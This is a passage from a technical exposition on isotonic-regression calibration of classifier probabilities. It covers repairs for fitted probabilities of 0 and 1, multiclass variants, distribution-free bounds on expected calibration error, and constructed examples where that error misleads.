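The test set is also likely to contain a case that contradicts a fitted probability of 0 or 1. Suppose the test and calibration sets have the same number of negatives and the scores are continuous. The highest-scored negative overall is equally likely to be in either set, so with probability 1/2 some test negative outscores every calibration negative. If the test set has ten times as many negatives, this probability rises to 10/11. The test negative gets a fitted probability of exactly 1 if at least one calibration positive lies between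 it and the highest calibration negative, which is usually the case when most cases near the top are positive. In the same way, a low-scoring test positive can get a fitted probability of exactly 0.

One such case makes the average log loss infinite, but it adds at most 1 to the sum of Brier scores, or 0.0001 to the average over 10,000 cases. Programs often avoid the infinity by keeping probabilities a tiny distance from 0 and 1, so the published log loss of an isotonic fit can depend partly on this software setting. A single wrong prediction of 0 or 1 adds 34.5 to the sum of log losses if the distance is $10^{-15}$, and 16.1 if it is $10^{-7}$.

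There are several repairs:

- Berta, Bach and Jordan use Laplace smoothing, which adds imaginary examples to each block. With one positive and one negative added, a block of three positives gets 4/5. Applying this to a finished fit can reverse the order, though. A block with 90 positives out of 100 becomes 0.89, and a single positive above it becomes 0.67.
- Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, a guide for insurance pricing, recommends merging the smallest bins with each other and the largest bins with each other. In the ten-point example, merging the two blocks at each end leaves two blocks, with values 0.2 and 0.8.
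- The single probability from Venn-Abers prediction never reaches 0 or 1. The value $p_0$ comes from a fit in which the new case has the label 0, so it is below 1 by the argument above, and $p_1$ is above 0 for the same reason. For a new score of 0.97, $p_0 = 3/4$ and $p_1 = 1$, which gives 0.8.

All three happen to give 0.8 at the top of the ten-point example, where the plain fit gives 1.

### What the fit assumes

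Isotonic regression assumes that the true calibration curve never falls, so cases with higher scores are at least as likely to be positive. Wüthrich constructs an insurance example in which this fails. Premiums run from 800 to 1,200. Expected claims exceed the premium by about 42 for premiums up to 1,000 and fall short of it by 25 above that, so they drop by about 67 as the premium passes 1,000. The isotonic fit gives a flat price across the middle, over a stretch that would be about 67 wide with unlimited data because the curve rises one for one on either side of the drop.

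This fit is still calibrated, so ECE would not show a problem. But it loses refinement because it assigns the same price to customers with different expected claims.

A wide block can also result from few or noisy data. Telling which is the case requires fresh labelled cases, because in the calibration set the lower part of a PAV block always has a mean label at least as high as the upper part. Wüthrich recommends isotonic regression for inspecting calibration but often finds the result too crude for setting prices.

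Some evidence suggests that the monotonicity assumption helps more than it hurts in practice. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues tried boosted trees as a general-purpose calibration map on 832 binary experiments, and constraining the trees to be non-decreasing improved the results.

Like other post-hoc methods, the fit also assumes that the calibration set comes from the same population as future cases. If positives become rarer, for example, the fitted values can be too high. Brümmer and du Preez offer a correction for this change. They convert each fitted value into a likelihood ratio by dividing its odds by the overall odds of a positive in the calibration set, and prove that the ratio doesn't depend on the overall frequency one assumes. Multiplying the ratio by the new overall odds gives the corrected odds. In the ten-point example, half of the examples are positive, so the overall odds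 are 1 and the block with value 1/3 has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. If only 10% of future cases are positive, its corrected odds are 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18, a probability of about 0.05. The correction is valid only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution. After other kinds of shift, the map generally has to be refitted on new labels.

Finally, the method uses only a single score per example, so it can't restore information that the score leaves out. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the example of a model that scores everything 0.5 when half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.1. Its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a model that gave each case its true probability, and no function of the score can make up the difference.

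### More than two classes

Isotonic regression needs scores that can be ordered, but with three or more classes each example has a list of probabilities, and lists have no natural order. The standard workaround, one-versus-rest, fits a separate isotonic regression for each class, using the predicted probability of that class as the score and whether the example belongs to it as the label. It then divides each example's calibrated probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.

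Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and the three maps turn these into 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15. These sum to 0.90, so rescaling gives 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The predicted class has changed from the first to the second because each class has its own map. Rescaling can't change the order, since it divides every value by the same number. But it raises the probability of class 1 from 0.30, the observed frequency in its block, to 0.33, so the probability no longer matches that frequency.

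Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, say that one-versus-rest calibration assumes "category independence", meaning that the chance that a class is correct depends only on that class's own predicted probability. They object that the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) can carry quite different uncertainty, but the map for the first class treats them identically.

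Exact zeros are also much more common with many classes. With 5,000 calibration images and 100 classes, each class has about 50 positives. A new image has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring lower on its true class than all 50 positives, and the fit then usually gives the true class a probability of 0. That would affect up to 2% of test images, each with an infinite log loss.

A simpler alternative pools the probabilities of all classes into one large binary problem and fits a single map for every class. One non-decreasing map can't reverse the order of two classes, though it can make them equal. Pooling also avoids the shortage of positives, but it assumes that the model is miscalibrated in the same way for every class. This method still fits the map before rescaling.

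Arad and Rosset's first method, NA-FIR, keeps the single shared map but chooses it to minimise the log loss of the probabilities *after* rescaling. This problem is no longer convex, and PAV can't solve it. The algorithm starts from the PAV blocks, splits some of them, and makes up to 100,000 small random changes to the block values, always keeping them in order.

Their other method, SCIR, sorts each example's probabilities from largest to smallest and computes running totals. For the probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. A total is labelled 1 if the true class is among those counted so far and 0 otherwise, so if the true class is the one with 0.3, the labels are 0, 1 and 1. SCIR fits a map from the total and the rank to the chance that the true class is among those counted so far, and the map must not decrease as either increases. The calibrated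 probability of each class is the difference between neighbouring fitted totals, so the probabilities sum to 1, but the order of the classes can change.

Arad and Rosset tested 75 models on seven image and text data sets. These are their results for one of them, a DenseNet-121 network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100:

| Method | Accuracy | Top-class ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 75.48% | 20.98% | 2.056 |
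| Temperature scaling | 75.48% | 5.06% | 1.190 |
| One-versus-rest isotonic | 75.28% | 7.96% | 1.718 |
| One shared isotonic map | 75.51% | 7.56% | 1.194 |
| NA-FIR | 75.51% | 4.91% | 1.112 |
| SCIR | 75.20% | 1.57% | 1.204 |

One-versus-rest calibration lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The shared map changed accuracy by 0.03 points even though it can't reverse the order of two classes, presumably because of ties for first place. The log loss for one-versus-rest is finite, so the code must be keeping exact zeros out of the logarithm. SCIR has by far the lowest ECE but a worse log loss than temperature scaling, which Arad and Rosset attribute to probabilities close to zero.

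NA-FIR had the best average rank for log loss on five of the seven data sets. Temperature scaling ranked best on a set of food photographs, and matrix scaling, a parametric method with many more parameters, ranked best on Yelp reviews, which had 2,500 calibration examples per class. Temperature scaling takes seconds, while the two new methods, NA-FIR and SCIR, took about 15 minutes and about two hours on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

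Berta, Bach and Jordan bin the whole list of probabilities at once. Their algorithm repeatedly cuts the space of possible predictions into one region per class, gives each region the average label of its examples, and rejects cuts that would break a multiclass version of the ROC ordering. With two classes, it reduces to isotonic regression. They tested it only with three and four classes, and the search for cutting points becomes computationally demanding as the number of classes grows.

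Bao, Eshraghi and Wang (2026), in *Brenier Isotonic Regression*, replace "non-decreasing" with a condition that makes sense for lists, called cyclic monotonicity. Take any group of examples, each with an input list $z_i$ and an output list $u_i$, and pass the outputs round in a circle so that each example gets its neighbour's. The condition is that this never reduces the total squared distance between inputs and outputs:

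$$\sum_i \lVert z_i - u_i\rVert^2 \le \sum_i \lVert z_i - u_{i+1}\rVert^2.$$

For two examples, this simplifies to $(z_1 - z_2)\cdot(u_1 - u_2) \ge 0$, so the output never moves against the input's direction of change. When each example has a single number, this is the ordinary order constraint, and Bao and colleagues prove that their method then gives the same answer as isotonic regression. The softmax function, which neural networks use to turn logits into probabilities, also satisfies the condition.

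The algorithm fits the map by choosing a limited number of lists of output probabilities, matching the calibration examples to them at the lowest total squared distance, and adjusting the lists to reduce the squared error against the labels. Each output is a valid set of probabilities, so it needs no rescaling. However, cyclic monotonicity doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. For example, adding the same small correction to every prediction is cyclically monotone but can change which class has the highest probability.

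Bao and colleagues recalibrated a small neural network and a linear support vector machine on six small data sets. With 15 output lists, their method had a lower calibration error than one-versus-rest isotonic regression in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its accuracy was similar to that of the other methods. They say the main obstacle is the amount of computation it needs. *CalArena* doesn't include NA-FIR, SCIR or this method, so the evidence for each comes from the people who proposed it.

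Coarser maps also had lower calibration errors in that experiment. When Bao and colleagues cut the number of output lists to very few, the error kept falling while the log loss got worse, and they attributed the fall to averaging over many different predictions. The algorithm of Berta, Bach and Jordan had some of the lowest calibration errors in the same comparison, including 0.009 on one data set where the uncalibrated model had 0.553, but its accuracy was no longer competitive.

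## What has been proved about isotonic calibration on new data

Isotonic regression has an ECE of zero on its own calibration set whatever the labels are, so a guarantee for new cases needs a separate proof. The strongest guarantees are *distribution-free*, meaning they hold for every distribution of scores and labels, as long as the calibration examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

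### Why Platt scaling has no such guarantee

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, call a recalibrated model $h$ $(\varepsilon, \alpha)$-calibrated if

$$\Pr\big(\,\lvert \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h(X)] - h(X) \rvert \le \varepsilon\,\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where the probability covers both the random calibration set and the new case. They prove that if a method always gives different scores different outputs, it can't achieve this for every distribution with an $\varepsilon$ that shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and a related parametric method called beta calibration all fit strictly increasing maps, so the result applies to them. It also rules out a distribution-free bound on their ECE that shrinks to zero, because a small average gap would mean that large gaps are rare.

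For example, suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a case is positive exactly when the twelfth decimal of its score is odd. In any calibration set of realistic size, the labels look like coin flips, so Platt scaling fits a nearly flat map with outputs close to 0.5. Because the map isn't exactly flat, each score gets a different output. All cases with a given output therefore have the same label, so the true frequency there is 0 or 1 and the population ECE is about 0.5. If the labels really were coin flips, the same calibration set could easily have come up, and the same map would have an ECE near zero, so the data don't show which situation holds.

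The general proof has three steps:

1. If the map is one-to-one, knowing the output is the same as knowing the score. The output plus or minus $\varepsilon$ is then a confidence interval for the true calibration curve at that score, with a width of $2\varepsilon$.
2. Draw a very long list of cases from the real distribution and treat the list as the whole population. A calibration set drawn from the list looks just like one drawn from the real distribution. But if scores are continuous, each score appears only once in the list, so the "true frequency" at that score is a single case's label. An interval that works for every distribution must therefore contain the new case's label with probability $1-\alpha$.
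3. Now let the labels be fair coin flips. With probability at least $1-2\alpha$, the interval contains both the true frequency of 0.5 and the label, which is 0 or 1, so it is at least 0.5 wide. Its average width is then at least $0.5-\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the half-width $\varepsilon$ can't go below 0.2, even with unlimited calibration data.

This is a worst-case result. Platt scaling can have a very low ECE if the true calibration curve is roughly logistic, but nobody can prove this without assumptions about the curve.

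The theorem does not apply to isotonic regression because all the scores in a block share one output. The ECE then depends on the frequency of positives in each block, which a simple average estimates well. In the twelfth-decimal example, a block from 0.2 to 0.6 contains as many odd decimals as even ones. Its true frequency of positives is 0.5, and its fitted value will be close to that if the block contains many examples.

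Breaking the ties would undo this, even with an adjustment as small as the one Brümmer and du Preez describe. The probabilities would barely change, but the map would be one-to-one again, and in the twelfth-decimal example the population ECE would rise to about 0.5. The impossibility result therefore depends partly on how ECE is defined.

If most blocks contained one or two examples, their means would be poor estimates, so a guarantee also depends on how many blocks a fit can have.

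### The maximum number of blocks

For binary labels, Rossellini and colleagues work out exactly how many distinct values isotonic regression can produce at most from $n$ examples. Each block's value is its mean label, which is a fraction, and different blocks have different fractions. The number of distinct values is largest when the blocks use the fractions that need the fewest examples. The values 0 and 1 need one example each, 1/2 needs two, 1/3 and 2/3 need three each, and 1/4 and 3/4 need four each. Only fractions in lowest terms count, since 2/4, for example, equals 1/2.

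With ten examples, PAV can produce at most five distinct values. The values 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 need blocks of at least 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 examples, which add up to ten, and any other fraction would need at least four more. The labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, in order of score, reach this maximum, with block values 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. The earlier ten-point example had four distinct values.

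For larger $n$, number theory supplies the count. There are about $3K^2/\pi^2$ fractions with a denominator of at most $K$, and together they cost about $2K^3/\pi^2$ examples. Setting the cost equal to $n$ and solving for $K$ gives a maximum of about

$$\frac{3}{(4\pi^2)^{1/3}}\,n^{2/3} \approx 0.88\,n^{2/3}$$

distinct values. At $n = 10$ this gives only 4.1, but the correction soon becomes relatively small. At $n = 1{,}000$ the formula gives 88 and the exact count is 89. Dimitriadis and colleagues had proved a limit of $3n^{2/3}$ in 2023, and the new constant is the best possible.

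The argument requires binary labels. If the labels were instead insurance claim amounts that rose steadily with the score, every example could be its own block.

### From blocks to a bound on ECE

Suppose the fit has $k$ blocks. Let $p_j$ be the share of new cases that fall in block $j$, $\bar y_j$ the block's fitted value and $\mu_j$ its true frequency of positives. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\,\lvert \bar y_j - \mu_j \rvert.$$

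Block $j$ contains about $np_j$ calibration examples, so its mean typically differs from the block's true event rate by roughly $1/\sqrt{np_j}$. The expected calibration error weights this difference by $p_j$, which gives $\sqrt{p_j/n}$. The sum over all $k$ blocks is at most $\sqrt{k/n}$, with equality when the blocks are equally large. When $k$ is at its maximum of about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$, this bound is of order $n^{-1/6}$.

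The difficulty is that PAV looks at the labels to decide where the blocks begin and end, so the labels in a block aren't a fresh sample. Rossellini and colleagues deal with this by bounding the error for every possible interval of scores at once, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. Their result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{12\,k\,L}{n}} + \frac{4k}{n}\left(\frac{L}{3}+2\right), \qquad L = \ln\frac{2en}{\delta}.$$

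The bound on the ECE of isotonic regression on new data is of order $n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}$. It assumes only binary labels and independent draws from one distribution, and it is reportedly the first non-trivial distribution-free bound on this error.

The theorem covers the block version of the fit, not scikit-learn's interpolated version, which is one-to-one in the gaps between blocks. Few new cases fall in these gaps. A fit with $k$ blocks has $k-1$ of them, and a gap between neighbouring calibration scores holds on average about $1/(n+1)$ of new cases. With 1,000 calibration examples, the gaps between blocks therefore hold about 0.9% of new cases if there are ten blocks, and about 9% if there are 89, the maximum. Even if every interpolated output were as wrong as possible, the ECE would exceed that of the block version by at most twice this share. This estimate is not part of the published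 theorem, but it suggests that interpolation makes little practical difference when the fit has few blocks.

### A faster rate and a weaker guarantee

The error shrinks much faster if the true calibration curve isn't too erratic. The evidence comes from *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues, 2023), which uses isotonic regression to recalibrate predictions of how much a treatment helps each patient. The paper assumes that the true curve has *bounded variation*, meaning that the sizes of its rises and falls add up to a finite total. A curve that rises from 0.1 to 0.8, drops to 0.5 and rises again to 0.9 has a total variation of 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.4. The true curve can therefore fall in places, although the fitted map never does.

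Under this assumption, they prove that the average squared gap between prediction and true frequency is at most of order $n^{-2/3}$. Their bound has an extra term for the error in estimating treatment effects, which isn't needed for ordinary labels. The ECE is the average gap, which is never larger than the square root of the average squared gap, so it is at most of order $n^{-1/3}$. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proves the same rate, also for curves of bounded variation.

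Halving the error takes eight times as many examples at a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, and slightly more than 64 times as many at $n^{-1/6}$ because of the logarithm. However, the faster rate has no explicit constant, so an analyst with 1,000 examples can't calculate a numerical bound from it. It also allows curves that vary a great deal, such as the one in the twelfth-decimal example, whose total variation is finite but about a trillion.

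Van der Laan and colleagues also prove that recalibration increases the root mean squared error of the predictions by at most an amount of order $n^{-1/3}$, again apart from the treatment-effect term. In their simulations, with 1,000 to 10,000 examples, a cross-validated version of the method substantially reduced the calibration error of random forests and boosted trees. It made little difference to models already well calibrated.

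*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker result about isotonic methods, but without any assumption about the curve. It extends the idea behind Venn-Abers prediction to forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, for example over tomorrow's temperature. The method produces a band of forecasts that always contains a calibrated one, so if the band is narrow, any forecast inside it is close to a calibrated forecast.

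A forecast can be close to a calibrated one and still have a high ECE. The model that scored ill patients 0.52 and healthy ones 0.51 is within 0.02 of the perfectly calibrated constant 0.50, yet its ECE is 0.495. This is why Rossellini and colleagues regard their result as stronger. The weaker notion has the advantage that shifting every probability by a millionth barely affects it, whereas the ECE can jump.

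Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel use a similar approach to construct intervals for single predictions. For a calibration set of any size, each interval contains a calibrated prediction with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Under further assumptions about the data, they also prove that the intervals based on isotonic regression shrink to zero width as the calibration set grows.

### Putting numbers into the bounds

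Histogram binning has a much sharper guarantee. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, analyse the version with $B$ bins that contain equal numbers of calibration examples. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the fitted value of every bin is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1)}}$$

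of the true frequency. The ECE is then also at most $\varepsilon$. With 10 bins, 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, each bin is accurate to about ±0.16. (Their version leaves out the examples that lie on the bin edges. Including them, as Zadrozny and Elkan did, adds 0.01.) The ECE averaged over possible calibration sets is smaller, at most about $\sqrt{B/2n} = 0.07$.

The proof is short because the bin edges depend only on the scores. Once the edges are known, the examples inside a bin behave like fresh independent draws from that range of scores, so the same data can set the edges and estimate the frequencies. This argument fails for isotonic regression, which uses the labels to set the edges. The argument also assumes that examples are independent, which neighbouring pixels in an image are not. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (Viti and Holler, 2026) adapts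 the binning guarantee to that case.

Rossellini and colleagues don't evaluate their bound numerically. The figures in this table are calculated here from the two published formulas, at 90% confidence.

| Calibration examples | Most blocks possible | Bound on isotonic ECE | Bound for 10-bin histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89 | 8.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 million | about 8,800 | 3.0 | 0.005 |
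| 1 billion | about 881,000 | 1.06 | 0.0002 |
| 1 trillion | about 88 million | 0.37 | 0.000005 |

An ECE can't exceed 1, so the isotonic bound is uninformative until the calibration set has about 1.45 billion examples. The bound doesn't fall below 0.1 until the set has about five quadrillion. One step of the proof is loose because it replaces the factor $1 + 2k/n$ with 3, although the factor is close to 1 for large $n$. Keeping the original factor lowers the 1.45 billion to about 50 million, which is still far more than most analysts have.

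Part of the difference between the two methods comes from the number of bins. Histogram binning with 89 bins and 1,000 examples would have a guarantee of only ±0.61. The rest comes from the need to cover every possible interval and from the constants.

The binning guarantee is also easy to satisfy with useless predictions. Gupta and Ramdas point out that a single bin needs only about 150 examples to be accurate to ±0.1 with 90% confidence, but it gives every case the same probability. More bins preserve more of the model's information but weaken the guarantee. As a compromise, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 examples, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000.

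### What a loose bound means

A bound of 8.8 at 1,000 examples gives no information about the actual error of isotonic regression. For a rough idea of the scale, suppose the fit had ten blocks of 100 examples, each block with a true frequency of 0.5. The block means would differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 on average, so the ECE would be about 0.04. This is only a guide, because the calculation treats the blocks as fixed in advance.

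Guarantees proved for histogram binning have required more data than the method needed in an experiment. An earlier guarantee, for a version that sets the bin edges on separate data, required about 17,500 examples for calibration within 0.1 in 90% of cases with 10 bins. Gupta and Ramdas found that 1,000 were enough when predicting which credit card customers would default. Their own theorem, for the version that uses all the data both to set the edges and to estimate the probability in each bin, lowered the requirement to 1,500, while 500 were enough in the experiment.

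They also tested isotonic regression on the same data. It did well on the share of cases whose predicted probability was close to the true frequency, but badly when every distinct output had to be accurate. They attribute this to the great variation in the size of isotonic blocks, since the small ones have large errors that affect few cases. Such errors are consistent with a bound on ECE, which weights each block by its share of cases, but they matter to someone who acts on the output of a small block, such as one at the very top.

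Rossellini and colleagues think their bound is loose, mainly because it allows for up to $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ blocks, a number reached only by a contrived sequence of labels. For an increasing trend with Gaussian noise, Meyer and Woodroofe proved in 2000 that the expected number of blocks is at most of order $n^{1/3}$, and simulations by Rossellini and colleagues suggest that this also holds for binary labels. If the number of blocks $k$ is of order $n^{1/3}$, then $\sqrt{k/n}$ gives an ECE of order $n^{-1/3}$, the same rate that van der Laan and colleagues obtained. Rossellini and colleagues also expect this rate whenever the true curve never decreases, because the fit then approaches the true curve.

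They add that the bound may be close to the true value if the examples are exchangeable (every ordering of them is equally likely) but not independent. In that case, someone could construct a population whose calibration sets always contain the worst-case sequence of labels.

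## Cases in which expected calibration error gives the wrong verdict

The theorems about isotonic regression bound its ECE, which is useful only if a low ECE indicates a good forecast. Several small constructed examples show that it may not, each for a different reason.

### A constant forecast

ECE compares stated probabilities with frequencies, so a model that gives every case the base rate, the overall frequency of positives, has an ECE of zero. But it can't separate positives from negatives, like the earlier model that scored all 100 patients 0.50. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) makes the same point with photographs of dogs and cats.

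A constant score can have a lower ECE than a more informative model even when the constant differs from the base rate. The 100 invented cases in the three-bin table near the start had a mean score of 0.42, an overall frequency of 0.38 and a binned ECE of 0.10. Giving all 100 cases a score of 0.42 would lower the ECE to 0.04. The lowest bin, where the scores were too low, contributed 0.03 to the original ECE, and the other two, where they were too high, contributed 0.07. Pooling the cases offsets these errors and leaves only the difference. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that for any scores and any labels, replacing every score with the average score never raises the ECE.

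Isotonic regression gives many cases the same value, so part of its low ECE can come from this pooling and not from better probabilities. Platt and temperature scaling never merge two scores, so pooling can't lower their ECE.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose two scores, 0.61 and 0.69, are equally common in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, and that 70% of the cases scored 0.61 and 60% of those scored 0.69 are positive. The mean score and the frequency of positives are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the binned ECE. But each score is off by 0.09, so the population ECE of these cases is 0.09.

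For any choice of bins and any model with continuous, one-to-one scores, Kumar and colleagues construct a distribution of labels for which the binned ECE is zero and the true ECE is at least 0.49. In every bin, the model's scores are too high half the time and too low the other half. They also prove that with unlimited test data, the binned ECE never exceeds the true ECE.

Experiments suggest that some cancellation within bins happens in practice. After Platt scaling of an image classifier on ImageNet, the measured top-class calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Finer bins also add sampling noise, which pushes a plain estimate upward, so only the part of the rise that exceeds the effect of noise is evidence of cancellation.

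A better estimator can't solve the problem in general. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, adapt a known result about squared ECE. If a model's scores cover some interval around a value $c$, then for any estimator and any test set size, some distribution of labels makes the estimate wrong on average by at least $c(1-c)/2$, minus an arbitrarily small amount. At $c = 0.5$, this bound is 0.125.

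Their own measure, rankECE, avoids bins. It sorts the test cases by score, multiplies each case's error (label minus score) by that of the next case, and averages the products. Suppose the scores in the example differ slightly from case to case but stay close to 0.61 or 0.69. The expected error is about +0.09 for cases near 0.61 and about −0.09 for cases near 0.69. The expected product of two neighbours' errors is therefore about 0.0081 in both groups, so the positive and negative errors don't cancel. With at least four test cases, the expected value of rankECE is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. It can still be far too low if the true frequency jumps between neighbouring scores, as in the twelfth-decimal example.

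### A tiny change in the scores

Błasiok and colleagues' objection to ECE applies even with unlimited data and no binning. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common kinds of input, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A model that predicts 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero, but a model that predicts 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second has an ECE of 0.499.

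The jump occurs because ECE groups cases by their exact score. When both kinds share the score 0.5, their labels average 0.5. Once the scores differ, ECE compares each score with the label frequency of its own kind, which is 0 or 1. The Brier score barely changes, from 0.250 to 0.249, but its refinement term falls from 0.25 to 0 and its calibration term rises from 0 to 0.249.

Binned ECE depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose a model scores half its inputs 0.499, all of them negative, and the other half 0.501, all of them positive. With 15 equal-width bins, both scores fall in the same bin and the binned ECE is zero. With ten, 0.5 is a bin edge and the binned ECE is 0.499. Błasiok and colleagues think neural networks are often in a similar position, because nearly every input gets its own score, and that ECE then greatly overstates how far the model is from calibrated.

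### Distance from calibration

Their alternative is the *distance from calibration*, the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) = \inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,\lvert f(X) - g(X)\rvert.$$

A calibrated model divides the inputs into groups and predicts each group's frequency of positives. With two kinds of input, only two models are calibrated. One predicts 0.5 for both kinds, and the other predicts 0 for one kind and 1 for the other. The model with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 is 0.001 away from the first, so its distance from calibration is 0.001.

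ECE is the distance from a model to the calibrated model that replaces each score with the true frequency at that score. Here that distance is 0.499. The distance from calibration is the distance to the nearest calibrated model, so it can never exceed the ECE.

This distance is hard to compute. It depends on the inputs as well as the scores, because the nearest calibrated model may give different values to inputs that share a score. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a measure based only on scores and labels can determine the distance at best up to a square, so distances on the order of 0.1 and 0.01 can be indistinguishable. Qiao (2026) proves in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard even when the data distribution is fully known, so a fast general algorithm probably doesn't exist. Estimating the distance from samples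 also takes more data as the number of possible inputs grows. For a million possible inputs and an accuracy of 0.01, Qiao's lower bound is on the order of 100,000 samples.

Błasiok and colleagues therefore identify substitutes that analysts can compute from scores and labels. One is the *smooth calibration error*,

$$\sup_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,w(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\,\big],$$

where the weight $w$ stays between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than the score does. Without the second restriction, the best weight would be +1 wherever the score is too low and −1 wherever it is too high, and the result would be the ECE. With it, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, which gives a smooth calibration error of 0.0005.

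People who want to keep using bins can add the width of the widest bin to the binned ECE. If the binned ECE is known exactly, the sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With 15 equal-width bins, this adds 0.067, which is more than many published ECEs.

A model can be close to calibrated and still lead someone who acts at a threshold to make bad decisions. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give an example in which 75% of cases are positive. A model scores every positive just below 0.75 and every negative just above it, so its scores are almost identical to a constant prediction of 0.75, which is calibrated. If a false alarm has a loss of 0.75 and a miss has a loss of 0.25, the best rule is to act when the probability is at least 0.75. Someone who applies this rule to the scores acts on every negative and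 no positive, for an average loss of 0.375. Someone who knew the true frequency at each score would make no mistakes.

In this example, the distance from calibration can be arbitrarily small while the ECE stays above 0.375. The jump in ECE, which looked like a defect in the two-point example, is a useful warning here.

### Classes other than the top one

Top-class ECE can be zero in a two-class problem even when the probability of the positive class is wrong everywhere. With more classes, more of the predicted probabilities can be wrong without affecting it. Kumar and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. Suppose that among patients with this prediction, 50% have a benign tumour, 30% have the aggressive cancer and 20% have something else. The top-class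 ECE is zero because benign tumours are exactly as common as predicted. The calculation doesn't include the error of 20 percentage points in the probability of aggressive cancer.

Top-class ECE can be zero even when a model's confidence is wrong for every class it predicts. In an example from *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021), a model predicts disease 1 for half the patients and disease 2 for the other half, always with a confidence of 0.6. It is right for 20% of the first group and 100% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so its top-class ECE is zero, but its confidence is off by 0.4 in both groups. Gupta and Ramdas propose comparing confidence with accuracy separately for each predicted class, which gives an error of 0.4 here.

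The same paper reports a milder version of this in a ResNet-50 network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In the bin with confidence from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence of 0.545 was close to the accuracy. But the network was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted class 1, and about 90% of the time when it predicted class 8. These figures are probably noisy, since about 92% of test images had a confidence above 0.9, leaving few for this bin. Across four networks and many bin counts, the error calculated by predicted class was often two or three times the usual top-class ECE.

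Checking each class's probability separately would catch the error in the tumour example. The strictest standard requires the whole list of probabilities to match the frequencies, but Gupta and Ramdas note that this becomes infeasible to verify with as few as four or five classes.

### A rare group

ECE weights each error by the share of cases it affects. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a score of 0.1 and a true risk of 0.6, and the model is perfectly calibrated for everyone else. The ECE is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. A model that is off by 0.02 for every patient has an ECE twice as high, although it would rarely mislead anyone. The maximum calibration error would reveal the error in the 200 patients' scores. Background voxels can dominate the ECE of a segmented scan in the same way.

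The ECE and the maximum calibration error can both be zero even when a group of patients is badly calibrated, if other patients share the group's score. Suppose all 10,000 patients have a score of 0.1, and the true risk is 0.59 for 200 of them and 0.09 for the other 9,800. That makes 118 + 882 = 1,000 positives, or 10%, which matches the score, so both errors are zero. Finding the miscalibration requires knowing the group and calculating its ECE separately, which gives 0.49.

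The ResNet-50 network is a small real example. In its top bin, confidence and accuracy differed by about 0.01 overall, but by about 0.05 when the network predicted class 4, which made up roughly 8% of all test images.

### Forecasters who gain by misreporting

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can sometimes lower the measured ECE by reporting different ones. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure *truthful* if reporting the true probabilities at least approximately minimises its expected value. In their example, events come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, an event that never happens and an event that always happens.

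An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads usually differs a little from 50, and the expected ECE is about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also starts with 0.5, but then uses the certain events to balance the books:

- After heads, the forecaster reports 0.5 for the event that never happens.
- After tails, the forecaster reports 0.5 for the event that always happens.

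The forecaster gives a 50% chance to 100 events whose outcomes are certain. Exactly half of the events with a forecast of 0.5 then happen, and the ECE is zero.

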